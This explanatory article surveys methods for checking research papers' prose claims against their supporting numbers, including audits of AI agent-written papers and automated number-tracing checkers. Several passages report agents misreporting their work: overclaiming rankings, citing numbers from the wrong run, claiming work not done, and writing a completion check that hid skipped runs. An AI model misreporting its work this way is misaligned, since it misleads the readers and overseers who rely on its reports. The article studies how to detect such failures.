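# Checking prose claims in research write-ups against the numbers that support them

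## What can be wrong with a sentence whose numbers are all real?

A research paper gives its results twice, as numbers in tables and figures and as sentences about what those numbers mean. Checking prose claims means comparing the two and finding where the sentences claim more than the results support. Reviewers and editors have always done some of this by hand. The need has grown since AI agents (large language models that run code and write files over many steps, with little supervision) began running experiments and writing whole papers about them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often read an agent's report without seeing the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

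An agent can get every number right and still write a sentence that the numbers do not support. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, found in an audit of the records of 300 agent runs. An agent running on the model Kimi-K3 had developed SPCD, a method of parallel decoding, in which a language model produces several tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The agent designed SPCD to make better use of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to process earlier text again. It compared SPCD with a baseline labelled MR on two benchmarks, HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For each token generated, the model processed about half as many text positions with SPCD as with MR.

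The agent had never made such a measurement for n-gram speculation, a rival technique, and for that reason deleted the value it had first entered. It also wrote that it could not give another system, Fast-dLLM/Dream, a valid comparable figure. Yet in its conclusion it called SPCD "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders".

The agent was fairly careful with the numbers themselves. The advantage over MR came from real runs, and the one unmeasured figure never reached the final text. But the agent also ranked SPCD above all parallel decoders, which required figures for the others that it had noted it lacked. The evidence supported a narrower claim, that SPCD processes about half as many positions per token as MR on HumanEval and GSM8K.

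### Four questions about one number

A *claim* is a sentence, or part of one, that asserts something the paper's evidence could support or undermine. Writers often put two claims in one sentence ("A is faster than B because it caches more"), and evidence for the first may not support the second. *Evidence* means the measurements and derivations that bear on a claim, whether they are in the paper's tables or in the code, logs and output files behind them. The *scope* of a claim is the range of cases (datasets, models, populations, conditions) it applies to. An *overclaim* is a claim that goes beyond its evidence in scope, strength, comparison or causal content.

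By this definition, an overclaim can be true. SPCD may be the most cache-efficient parallel decoder, but the agent had no grounds for writing that it is. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which studies exaggeration in machine-learning papers, notes that such claims are rarely outright false. That is one reason ordinary fact-checking, which sorts statements into true and false, is poorly suited to the problem.

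Four separate questions arise about a number and the sentence around it:

- Is the number real, in that some actual run or measurement produced it?
- Does it measure the quantity that the writer attaches it to?
- Does the sentence follow from it?
- Was the experiment sound?

A *wrong-source number* is a value that exists in the records but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run from the one in the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found examples when they checked numbers from agent-written papers against the agents' own files. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra CNOT operations (a basic step in quantum computing) that a method required. In the files, 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken, so searching for the value alone would not have revealed the mistake. Another paper reported 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching entry was a standard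 deviation from a different run.

A sentence can also report real numbers from an unsound experiment. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues certify a number, they mean that the recorded outputs support it, and they note that the underlying experiment may still be scientifically unsound. For example, the researchers may have tuned their own method for weeks but run the baseline with its default settings, or let test data leak into training. The comparison would then be invalid even though every number can be traced to its run.

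In the SPCD case, the measured ratio is real and belongs to the comparison the agent made, but it doesn't support the superlative. Whether the agent implemented MR fairly is a separate question about soundness. Checking prose claims mostly means checking whether the writer has attached the number to the right quantity, and then whether the number supports the claim. Fabricated data and bad experimental design call for other methods, such as forensic statistics and replication.

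### One table, five sentences

An invented example shows how much can go wrong in the step from number to sentence. Suppose that researchers compare two text classifiers, A and B, on three datasets and obtain these results:

| Dataset (invented) | A, accuracy (%) | B, accuracy (%) | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 92.5 | 92.0 | 0.5 |
| News | 86.0 | 84.0 | 2.0 |
| Questions | 79.5 | 76.0 | 3.5 |
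| Mean | 86.0 | 84.0 | 2.0 |

Even here a writer can attach a number to the wrong thing, because 2.0 occurs twice. "A beat B by 2.0 points on Reviews" is wrong, even though 2.0 is in the table. Now suppose the experiment was sound and the researchers copy every figure correctly. They might then write any of the following.

| Sentence | What it adds to the results | What the writer would need to show |
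|---|---|---|
| "A scored higher than B on all three datasets, by 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 points, a mean of 2.0." | Nothing | The table |
| "A outperforms B on text classification." | Every other text-classification dataset | Results on datasets that represent the task, or a reason to think that these three do |
| "A substantially outperforms B." | A judgement that the lead is large | A standard for "substantial", and a lead that meets it |
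| "A is the best current method." | A ranking against every other method in use | Results for the strong competitors under the same conditions, and a search to establish which they are |
| "A outperforms B because its memory module retains context." | A cause | An experiment that changes the module alone, and a test of whether retained context is what helps |

"Text classification" covers contracts, medical notes, spam filters and documents in hundreds of languages, and three datasets sample very little of that. How far a few results can support a general claim is partly a statistical question. Oh (2026) argues in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* that testing a method on two or three datasets supports a limited claim, and that the problem is pairing such narrow evidence with expansive language.

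A checker has to decide in advance whether to judge a sentence as written or as a charitable insider would read it, because the same sentence can pass under one policy and fail under the other. Specialists read "outperforms B on text classification" as shorthand for "on the usual datasets, listed below", so one can object that the phrase misleads nobody in the field. But the shorthand works only for readers who have the table and know the convention, and a manager who reads the abstract, or a language model that summarizes it, may have neither. Oh considers a related objection, that experienced researchers already know how noisy benchmark rankings are, and grants it partial merit, but replies that this knowledge has not changed how people write.

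The word "substantially" raises a different problem, because how large a lead sounds depends on how it is expressed. Two points of accuracy may sound modest, but the same result cuts errors from 16.0% to 14.0%, or by one in eight, which sounds better. On Reviews the lead is half a point. Oh offers a more formal measure, borrowed from the statistician Jacob Cohen, which divides the mean lead by the standard deviation of the leads across datasets. That standard deviation is 1.5 here, so the ratio is 2.0 / 1.5, or about 1.33. Cohen's convention counts anything from 0.8 up as large.

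The ratio of 1.33 is not enough to justify "substantially", though it seems to support it. The ratio compares the lead with its variation from dataset to dataset, and does not show whether the lead is big enough to matter. If every lead were a tenth of its size, at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 points, the ratio would still be 1.33, but few readers would call a mean lead of 0.2 points substantial. Oh uses the thresholds to expose weak comparisons, and does not present them as uniquely correct or as a test that authors must pass.

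The invented table can't support "the best current method" because it compares A only with B. Oh lists what readers may expect from the phrase "state-of-the-art": a better average score, an improvement of meaningful size, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark. Authors usually check only the average. A would do well on the whole list, since it wins on every dataset and stays ahead whichever one is removed. But it could still lose to a third method, C, on every dataset, and the table has no results for C. This repeats the SPCD mistake. Oh's suggested replacements, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", wouldn't fix the sentence either, unless the benchmark included more than two methods.

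The last sentence in the list contains two causal claims, that the memory module produces A's lead and that it does so by retaining context. A and B may also differ in size, training data or tuning, and the table cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the module. An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system to measure what it contributes, could show that A loses its lead without the module. It would not show whether the module helps by retaining context or, say, by adding parameters. If the lead were widest on the shortest texts, where there is little context to retain, that would be evidence against the second claim, even though the figures in the table would still be correct.

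### The kinds of overclaim

Each of the four stronger sentences makes a different kind of overclaim. A writer can extend a result to untested cases (scope), exaggerate the size of a difference (degree), rank a method against rivals that nobody measured (missing comparison), or name a cause that no experiment isolated (cause). The example needs small changes to show two more kinds.

First, a sentence can overstate how certain a result is. Suppose that researchers ran each method once, found that A led B by half a point on Reviews, and wrote, "These results prove that A is more accurate than B on Reviews." The sentence names the right dataset and the right rival, and it doesn't describe the size of the lead. But "prove" is too strong, because the lead might vanish if they trained both methods again from different random starting values.

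James and colleagues wrote up one finding at several strengths while keeping the evidence fixed. The finding concerned embeddings, the numerical representations that a language model assigns to sentences. One version began "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at a central point, although the evidence consisted of plots and correlations. Another began "Our observations suggest" and described the convergence as one of several dynamics. Their scoring model, on a scale from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), gave the first version 0.85 and the second 0.1. The comparison isolates the effect of wording, though a single hand-made example cannot show that the model is accurate.

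The remaining kind of error is omission. Suppose the researchers had also run a fourth dataset, on which B won by 4.0 points. A's mean lead over all four would be 0.5 points, down from 2.0 over the first three. The sentence "A scored higher than B on three datasets, by 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 points" would still be literally true, but it would be an overclaim because it leaves out the fourth result. A reader who has only the paper cannot discover this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 800 agent runs, reports that many kinds of failure leave no trace in the final report and can be found only by comparing the manuscript with the code, logs and data.

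Other researchers have classified these problems in similar ways. Siow and colleagues' auditing system checks whether each claim's quantifiers and certainty stay within what the records show, whether every causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause, and whether unfavourable results appear in the conclusions. They have no separate criterion for degree, although "significant" is among the words they tell the system to look for.

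*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is from a different field, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but its checklist warns against three of the same kinds of overclaim. The first is inferring causation from probing alone. Probing shows that some piece of information can be read off a network's internal activity, not that the network uses it. The second is claiming generality from a single distribution of data. The third is writing "the" circuit, meaning the set of components that produces a behaviour, when the researchers have tested no alternatives. The word "the" alone makes this an overclaim, because it implies that no other circuit would suffice, when the researchers have shown only that this one does.

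One sentence can have several of these faults. "Substantially outperforms existing approaches" gets both the degree and the comparison wrong. Fixing one fault leaves the others in place, and a careful statement of scope can even make a bad explanation more believable. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had coding agents look for a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light at a simulated detector. Three of the five agents that worked without hints computed a measure that separated the particles well at close range. They attributed the separation to a sharper early burst of light from electrons. But in the agents' own simulated events, muons had the sharper burst, with 37% of their light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon, against 17% for electrons. Eulig concludes that honest hedging about where a measure works can accompany a false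 claim about why it works.

### Contradiction and insufficient support

Siow and colleagues classify misreported work by how it relates to the records. They call it fabrication if no real execution produced the result, and scientific reporting manipulation if the work took place but the records contradict the writer's description of it. They call a claim contribution inflation if the records neither support nor contradict it, and they put the SPCD superlative in this category.

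How hard a claim is to check depends on what is wrong with it. A checker can establish a contradiction with a single conflicting item. Alfaqeeh and colleagues quote typical verdicts from an LLM judge, a large language model asked to grade papers: the agent claimed 400 training epochs where the logs show 320, or ten random seeds where it had run nine. Finding the relevant line in the log largely settles such cases. In the invented example, one cell of the table is enough to refute "A beat B by 3.5 points on Reviews".

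The sentence "A outperforms B on text classification" can be an overclaim even though all three results agree with it. A checker that searches for contradictions will find none, and one that searches for related evidence will find plenty, all of it supportive. To identify the overclaim, a checker has to review all the relevant evidence and judge it against some standard of how much is enough. This may also require information from outside the paper, such as which rival methods exist.

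Three experts labelled 50 agent runs for Fei and colleagues and reached high overall agreement after five rounds of refining the categories (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Failures with a concrete trace, such as a code file that contradicts the report, were easier to agree on than failures that required judging the quality of the agent's thinking. The researchers treat their labels for the second kind as less reliable. That kind is broader than overclaiming, so the finding applies to overclaiming only by analogy.

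*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives more direct evidence that raters disagree about overclaims. In that study, five language models placed each claim, and the method behind it, on a scale of causal strength, and a claim counted as an overclaim if it ranked higher than its method. Four of the models rated 186 claims and the fifth rated 166. Even with this defined scale, the share they marked as overclaims ranged from 34% for DeepSeek-V3 to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash, which also reported the highest confidence in its ratings.

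Some kinds of insufficient support are easier to detect than others. A reader can often find a missing comparison by listing the methods the writer ranks and checking which ones were measured. In the SPCD run, the agent had almost written this list itself. Whether a claim's scope is too broad is harder to check, because someone must decide which untested cases are similar enough to the tested ones.

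Errors of degree are the hardest to identify because researchers don't agree on what would make some sentences true. They can check "A leads B by at least 2.0 points on average" against the figures, but for "A beats B by a large margin" they have not settled whether to count in points, in errors removed or in multiples of the variation between datasets, or where "large" begins on any of those scales. Two competent reviewers can therefore accept every figure in the table and disagree about the sentence without either being mistaken. James and colleagues regard overstatement as a matter of degree on which people may legitimately differ, so they keep every annotator's score instead of taking a majority vote.

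A checker can set a threshold for such wording and state it, in which case its verdict holds only relative to that threshold. Or it can flag the phrase and print the figures next to it, "2.0 points on average, 0.5 on Reviews", so that readers can judge whether the adjective fits.

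## What does tracing a number to its run prove about the sentence that uses it?

Printing figures next to a sentence helps readers judge its adjective only if those figures are the ones the sentence describes. Readers of ordinary papers can seldom check this, because authors publish their tables but not their output files. AI agents leave those files behind, and in October 2026 a benchmark made a large set of them public.

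Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. They proposed 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. Nine agents received the original papers with their code and data, and each wrote one follow-up per problem, for a total of 135 papers. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions stated every condition, including that each number in the paper had to trace to a log entry.

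An LLM judge, GPT-6-Astra, graded each paper four times against criteria grouped into three gates. The integrity gate covers honesty, such as whether reported values match recorded outputs and whether the method in the paper is the one in the code. The other two gates cover completeness and the scientist's own standard of success. A paper fails a gate if it fails any of that gate's criteria. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate, one of those also passed the completeness gate, and none passed all three. GPT-6-Astra was also one of the nine agents that wrote the papers, and it wrote 11 of the 21 that passed the integrity gate.

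Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, the judge most often found mismatches between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). It flagged only 21 for misleading comparisons or conclusions, the category closest to overclaiming.

That low count is hard to interpret because, when Lee and colleagues tested the judge against scientists, they did not ask the scientists whether a paper's conclusions were honest. They asked whether the paper had met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how it compared with the original. In one disagreement, the judge gave an agent credit for engaging with earlier methods because it had compared its own method with several of them. The scientist objected that the comparisons did not explain why the new method was designed as it was. A judge that accepts a comparison in place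 of an argument could miss overclaims in the same way.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity gate does not show whether an agent invented a number or copied it from the wrong file. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, using the released files. For each number, an annotator read the surrounding sentence or table cell, looked at the closest entries in the agent's files, and decided whether any entry gave that value for that quantity.

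Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The annotators traced 158 of these. Of the 53 that lacked support, only 6 were missing from the files, and the other 47 were wrong-source numbers, meaning real values that belonged to something else. One paper credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another reported the error from one random seed as the average over three.

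In the raw sample, 89% of the unsupported numbers were wrong-source numbers. The researchers had deliberately oversampled the kind of number their software could certify, and after correcting for this they estimate the share at 81%. They don't treat even the six missing values as invented, because some came from earlier literature and others looked like values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved.

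Two members of the research team assigned these labels. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled (kappa 0.89), but only after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Before that, kappa was 0.75. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, every time towards "wrong source". The study may therefore undercount numbers with the wrong source. The "four in five" figure is rough because it is based on only 53 unsupported results from one benchmark.

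### How the checker decides

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces the numbers automatically. It uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time and anyone can inspect the reasons for it.

The program first collects the numbers in the paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years. For each number, it stores the surrounding 160 characters as context or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then lists every number in the agent's result files and logs, with a label made from the file name and the key, column heading or log line that goes with the value. It ignores the agent's notes and code because finding a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

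The program then checks whether an entry rounds to the reported number, so 0.87487 in a file matches 0.8749 in the paper. For percentages, it also multiplies the entry by 100, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

The program then scores how well each matching entry's label fits the number's context. If C is the set of content words in the context and E the set in the label, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

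The numerator counts the words that the context and the label share. The denominator grows with the length of both, so a long, generic label that shares words with almost any context scores low. The pass mark is 0.12. Suppose a context has nine content words and a label has four. If they share one word, the score is 1 / (√12 × √9), or about 0.10, and the entry fails. If they share two, the score is 2 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.20, and the entry passes.

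A file with many similar values under similar labels can produce a high score by luck, so the program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. They lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units above and below it in the last decimal place, so for 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program certifies a number only if the reported value outscores every decoy. If a value passes the matching step but scores too low or fails to beat every decoy, the verdict is "unattributed". If no suitable entry has the value, the verdict is "untraced".

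In one example from the study, an agent wrote that the half-chain entropy (a physical quantity) "rises" to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in its files matched that number. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, scored 0.38, higher than any decoy. The program certified the number, and the annotators agreed that it was traceable.

The other sentence gave 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a network that turns sensor readings into an internal representation. The value occurs 24 times in that agent's files, so a plain search would have accepted it. But the best-scoring entry was a configuration setting the agent had chosen before training. Its score of 0.11 was just below the pass mark, so the program left the number unattributed. The annotators labelled the number wrong-source, but the program sometimes rejects good numbers that miss the pass mark by similarly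 small amounts.

### How well it did

Searching for the value alone is almost useless for finding wrong-source numbers. It accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other, because an agent's files contain so many values that most numbers appear somewhere in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also searched for deliberately wrong values, seven units off in the last decimal place, and 88% of those matched an entry.

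The table compares four methods on the 211 labelled results.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 (100%) | 50 (94%) |
| Value and word overlap | 95 (60%) | 8 (15%) |
| Value, word overlap and decoys (the full checker) | 78 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| LLM verifier | about 150 (95%) | 19 (36%) |

Of the 85 numbers the full checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, it judged 27 of 29 numbers correctly. Word overlap accounts for nearly all of this success. The decoys didn't improve precision on the labelled numbers, and they lowered recall somewhat. But they cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%, so they would matter more if agents began to invent numbers.

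The drawback is that the checker certifies only a small share of all reported results, which the researchers estimate at 23%. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable (80 of 126), so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "wrong" would usually have been mistaken. The researchers examined 37 such misses. In 13, the program had picked the right entry but scored it just too low, usually because the sentence contained many figures, which diluted the overlap. In 18 others, a wrong entry, often a log line or something with a vague label, had scored higher than the right one.

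The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 as the LLM verifier and gave it the same labelling guide, context and candidate entries that the annotators had used. It recognized almost twice as many traceable numbers as the checker did. But it also accepted 19 unsupported numbers, all of them wrong-source errors, the kind the researchers were looking for.

On the 129 results not used for tuning, the verifier and the checker both had 89% precision. The verifier accepted more unsupported numbers than the checker (11 against 6), but also more traceable ones (91 against 51). Nearly three-quarters of these results were traceable, and both methods would be less precise on a paper with more wrong-source numbers. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable. The researchers suggest using the checker to certify as many numbers as possible and a language model to sort the rest for human review.

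### A second judge passed twice as many papers

To check whether another judge would have failed so many papers on integrity, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them with the benchmark's own instructions and criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22.

Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), so favouritism by an OpenAI judge is unlikely to fully explain why OpenAI's agents came out ahead. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. It had also graded most of the papers only once. In a separate test on 52 papers, Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for 69%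 of papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. Neither team had human experts decide which judge was right when the two disagreed, so the result of 21 passes out of 135 holds for only one judge.

An LLM judge also checks far fewer numbers than the checker does. In the eight Claude Opus 5.5 papers that the checker could process, the judge GPT-6-Astra passed an average of 93% of integrity criteria. Yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in those papers, about the same as for agents that the judge rated poorly. It certified 63% for the agent GPT-5.6-Sol, which had a similar integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper. They suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the others, but they would need a labelled sample of that agent's numbers to confirm this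 hypothesis.

### Recording the evidence while writing

A system that writes its own papers can record the source of each number as it goes, while a checker given a finished paper has to work out which entry each number came from. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to trace through a recorded chain to a source that supports it. The researchers, who work at Google, also built a research system called ScientistOne to meet the standard and designed an audit to test finished papers from any system.

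The standard divides claims into four types. The table sets out what it requires for each, and what the researchers actually check.

| Type of claim | What the standard requires | Check on ScientistOne's finished draft | Check in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation ("Smith showed X") | The work exists and fits the description | A language model compares the claim with the work's abstract | Whether the work exists |
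| Numerical ("achieves 87.3%") | The value traces to a recorded output | A program compares it with the source that the writer named | Whether the headline score recurs when the code runs again |
| Methodological ("we use a 3-layer network") | The description matches the code | A program looks for overlapping text in the experiment log | Whether a language model finds that the method section matches the code |
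| Conclusion ("outperforms the baseline") | The claim follows from other supported claims by reasoning that others can verify | None | None |

The audit's fourth check looks for solutions that break the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program. It tests whether the experiment is sound, so it does not fill the gap in the last row.

ScientistOne does look for overclaims, but before it writes any prose. A language model first drafts an outline of the paper and tags each factual claim with its evidence, which can be a line in the experiment log, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. A program then checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is the right one, and counts hyperbolic words. Next, a language model criticizes the outline, looking for problems such as overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines. Another language model call rewrites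 the outline, removing unsupported claims and toning down those that go too far. The system runs this loop at most twice.

ScientistOne then writes the paper section by section. Meng and colleagues recognize that writing can introduce new errors, for instance through loose paraphrase, so they check the finished draft again. But this second check has rules for only three of the four types of claim. If the section writer turns the outline's "scores higher than the baseline" into "substantially outperforms existing approaches", no rule in the second check covers the change.

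### What the audit of 75 papers found

For the audit, Meng and colleagues ran ScientistOne and four other research systems on five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds. Each system attempted every problem three times, producing 15 papers. One problem's score depended on hardware speed, so the researchers excluded it from the score check, which covered the other 12 papers from each system.

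ScientistOne did best. The researchers reproduced all 12 of its scores by rerunning the code, compared with 5 to 11 for the other systems. None of its 337 references was invented, while 42 of the 201 from another system, DeepScientist, were. The method section matched the code in 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with 3 to 12 for the others.

The same team designed the standard, the winning system and the audit, and adapted the rival systems to tasks they were not built for. The team advises leaving one rival, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, out of two of the four comparisons because it was so poorly suited to the tasks.

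The audit also found wrong-source numbers in a setting unrelated to *Into the Unknown*. In four papers by AI Scientist-v2, the language model that wrote the text received scores from every stage of the search and reported one from a different version of the program. In one of these papers, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the text gave 25.39, a real score from an ablation run.

The researchers also checked whether the numbers in the finished papers agreed with their evidence tags, but only for ScientistOne. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 (98.1%) agreed. The researchers reviewed the other 12 and judged that at most four were real mismatches.

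This is weaker evidence than the earlier checker's similar-sounding precision. The system that wrote the sentence also chose the tag, and the researchers don't report having people check blind whether it chose the right line. The numerical comparison also allows a 5% difference between the number in the sentence and the number in the tagged line. In the invented example of classifiers A and B, whose mean accuracies were 86.0% and 84.0%, a writer could report B's mean as 86.0%, the same as A's, tag the line that gives 84.0%, and still pass.

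Meng and colleagues do not report such a rate for conclusion claims, or how many overclaims the criticism step caught or missed. They list checking conclusions as an open problem.

The ScientistOne researchers offer indirect evidence that overclaims get through their draft check. An automated reviewer gave ScientistOne's three papers on one problem overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. The researchers attribute the rejections partly to exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which the draft check had not caught, and say that accepted papers made restrained claims from the same data. They contrast this with a phrase like "sub-millisecond latency" in a paper whose table gives 7.9 milliseconds. A single cell of the table refutes that phrase, but to test "near-optimal", a checker would need to know the best achievable result and how close counts as near.

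### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate from Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker is good evidence that a number came from the result the sentence describes, but it verifies very little else in the sentence. The agent wrote that the entropy "rises" to 0.8749 bits. If it had written "falls", the overlap score would have been the same, as long as neither word appeared in the entry's label, and the checker would still have certified the number. To test the verb, someone has to find the earlier value and compare it with 0.8749.

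A number can also trace perfectly to a record of the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which the agent Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion check based on the schedule instead of the plan. All 41 scheduled runs had finished, so the check reported "41/41" complete, but four planned runs had never taken place.

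Suppose classifiers A and B were real and a checker had certified all six accuracies in their table. Readers could be fairly confident that each figure belonged to the classifier and dataset beside it, but they would know no more than before about which of the five sentences to believe. The checker would skip "A outperforms B on text classification" because it contains no number. It would also skip the sentences with "substantially", "the best current method" and "because its memory module retains context".

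The checker would examine only the careful sentence, which gives A's leads on the three datasets and their mean. If the researchers had worked out those leads while writing and never saved them, the checker might find no entry for 3.5 and mark it untraced, so the only sentence that the table supports could be the only one flagged. An overclaim can also contain a certified number. In "With a mean accuracy of 86.0%, A is the best current method", the checker could correctly certify 86.0, even though the researchers had compared A only with B.

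## How well can systems check a claim against abstracts, tables and figures?

A program that traces numbers cannot check a sentence that has none. Researchers in natural language processing start from the sentence instead, in a task called *claim verification*. A system receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Since 2020, researchers have built test sets of scientific claims, first with abstracts as the evidence and later with tables and figures.

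### Claims and abstracts

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task along with SciFact, a collection of 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 abstracts. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then read that abstract and decided whether it supports the claim, refutes it or gives too little information. When they chose support or refutation, they also marked the sentences that justified their label. Two people independently labelled 232 of the claim-abstract pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

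Each label describes how one abstract relates to one claim. Wadden and colleagues did not try to determine whether the claims were true, because that would require a systematic review by a team of experts.

They also built a system, VeriSci, which works in three steps:

1. It retrieves the three abstracts whose wording is most similar to the claim.
2. It selects the sentences in each abstract that bear on the claim.
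3. It labels each abstract on the basis of those sentences.

The researchers counted a result as correct only if the system found a relevant abstract, labelled it correctly and selected sentences that justified the label. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant abstracts it handles correctly). VeriSci scored 72.7 out of 100 when they gave it the right abstracts and 46.5 when it had to find them among the 5,183.

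Authors usually describe the papers they cite correctly, so citation sentences yield few claims that the cited abstract refutes. To get refuted claims, an expert wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding giveaways such as the word "not". To test whether the wording still revealed the label, the researchers trained a model on the claims alone. It chose the right label 44.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the same kind of model that also saw the evidence.

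A system can learn to detect negated claims without learning to detect overclaims. For example, one SciFact claim is that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, and the matching abstract reports that adult flies lived longer when fed the drug. The abstract contradicts the negation, "Rapamycin speeds up aging in fruit flies". It is consistent with the overclaim, "Rapamycin slows aging in animals", but covers only flies.

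In *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used negation on a much larger scale. With the language model Llama 2, they produced about 109,000 claims based on the results, discussion and conclusion sections of papers. For some of the refuted claims, they told the model to write "strong negations that are surely false". In one refuted claim, a model called AdaBERT "achieves inferior performance while significantly worsening the efficiency". A system could guess that this claim was labelled refuted without seeing any evidence, since authors seldom describe their own method that way.

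Kumar and colleagues created other refuted examples by pairing a claim with an unrelated paper. Such a paper does not discuss the claim, so it does not contradict it. The "refuted" label therefore covers both contradiction and insufficient support.

### When the evidence covers only a special case

A real user would search far more than 5,183 abstracts. In *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) had five systems search 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 of the SciFact claims. F1 fell by at least 15 points for every system, and the best system's score fell from 72.5 to 52.4. These scores are approximate because annotators labelled only the 732 claim-abstract pairs that four of the systems were most confident about, and the researchers assumed that the rest contained no evidence.

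The larger collection also contained evidence that did not match the scope of the claim. Annotators checked 206 pairs for this mismatch, with the following results.

| Scope of the evidence | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Matches the claim | 115 |
| More specific than the claim | 53 |
| More general than the claim | 18 |
| Related to the claim but different | 20 |

One pair matched the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals with an abstract reporting only that women with gynecological cancers survived longer when treated at teaching centres. Most of the relevant abstracts refuted another claim, that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one indicated a lower risk of thyroid cancer, and SciFact-Open counts that abstract as supporting the claim. A system could therefore give the answer SciFact-Open marks as correct and still endorse an overclaim.

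The 53 pairs in which the evidence is more specific than the claim have the same mismatch as an overclaim of scope, and a system scored on these labels loses no points for missing it. These pairs do not show that a quarter of authors overclaim, because the claims came from papers that cited other work, and the systems had found these abstracts by searching.

### Small language models in 2026

The systems in those tests are several years old. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three newer language models on 448 SciFact claims and 1,587 claims from CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research. For each claim, the model received the five most relevant sentences from a single source document and chose between "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence".

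The best model, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on the three labels) of 0.79. On the SciFact claims alone, the three models were right 70% to 78% of the time. The researchers removed the SciFact claims without evidence, so "not enough evidence" was never the right answer there. All three models are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters, so their scores do not show the best that language models can do. According to a study that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues cite, a model trained on SciFact already scored 88% in 2024 on a version of F1 weighted by how common each label is.

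"Not enough evidence" is usually the right label for an overclaim, so the most relevant mistake is to answer "support" instead. Of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, Qwen3 labelled 35 as "support", Llama 3.1 labelled 65 and Mistral 179. But Qwen3 also wrongly answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims.

But these counts are weak evidence about overclaims. Every claim labelled "not enough evidence" came from CliniFact and every contradicted claim came from SciFact, so differences between the two datasets may explain part of the result. The researchers also do not separate claims that slightly overstate the evidence from claims that have little to do with it.

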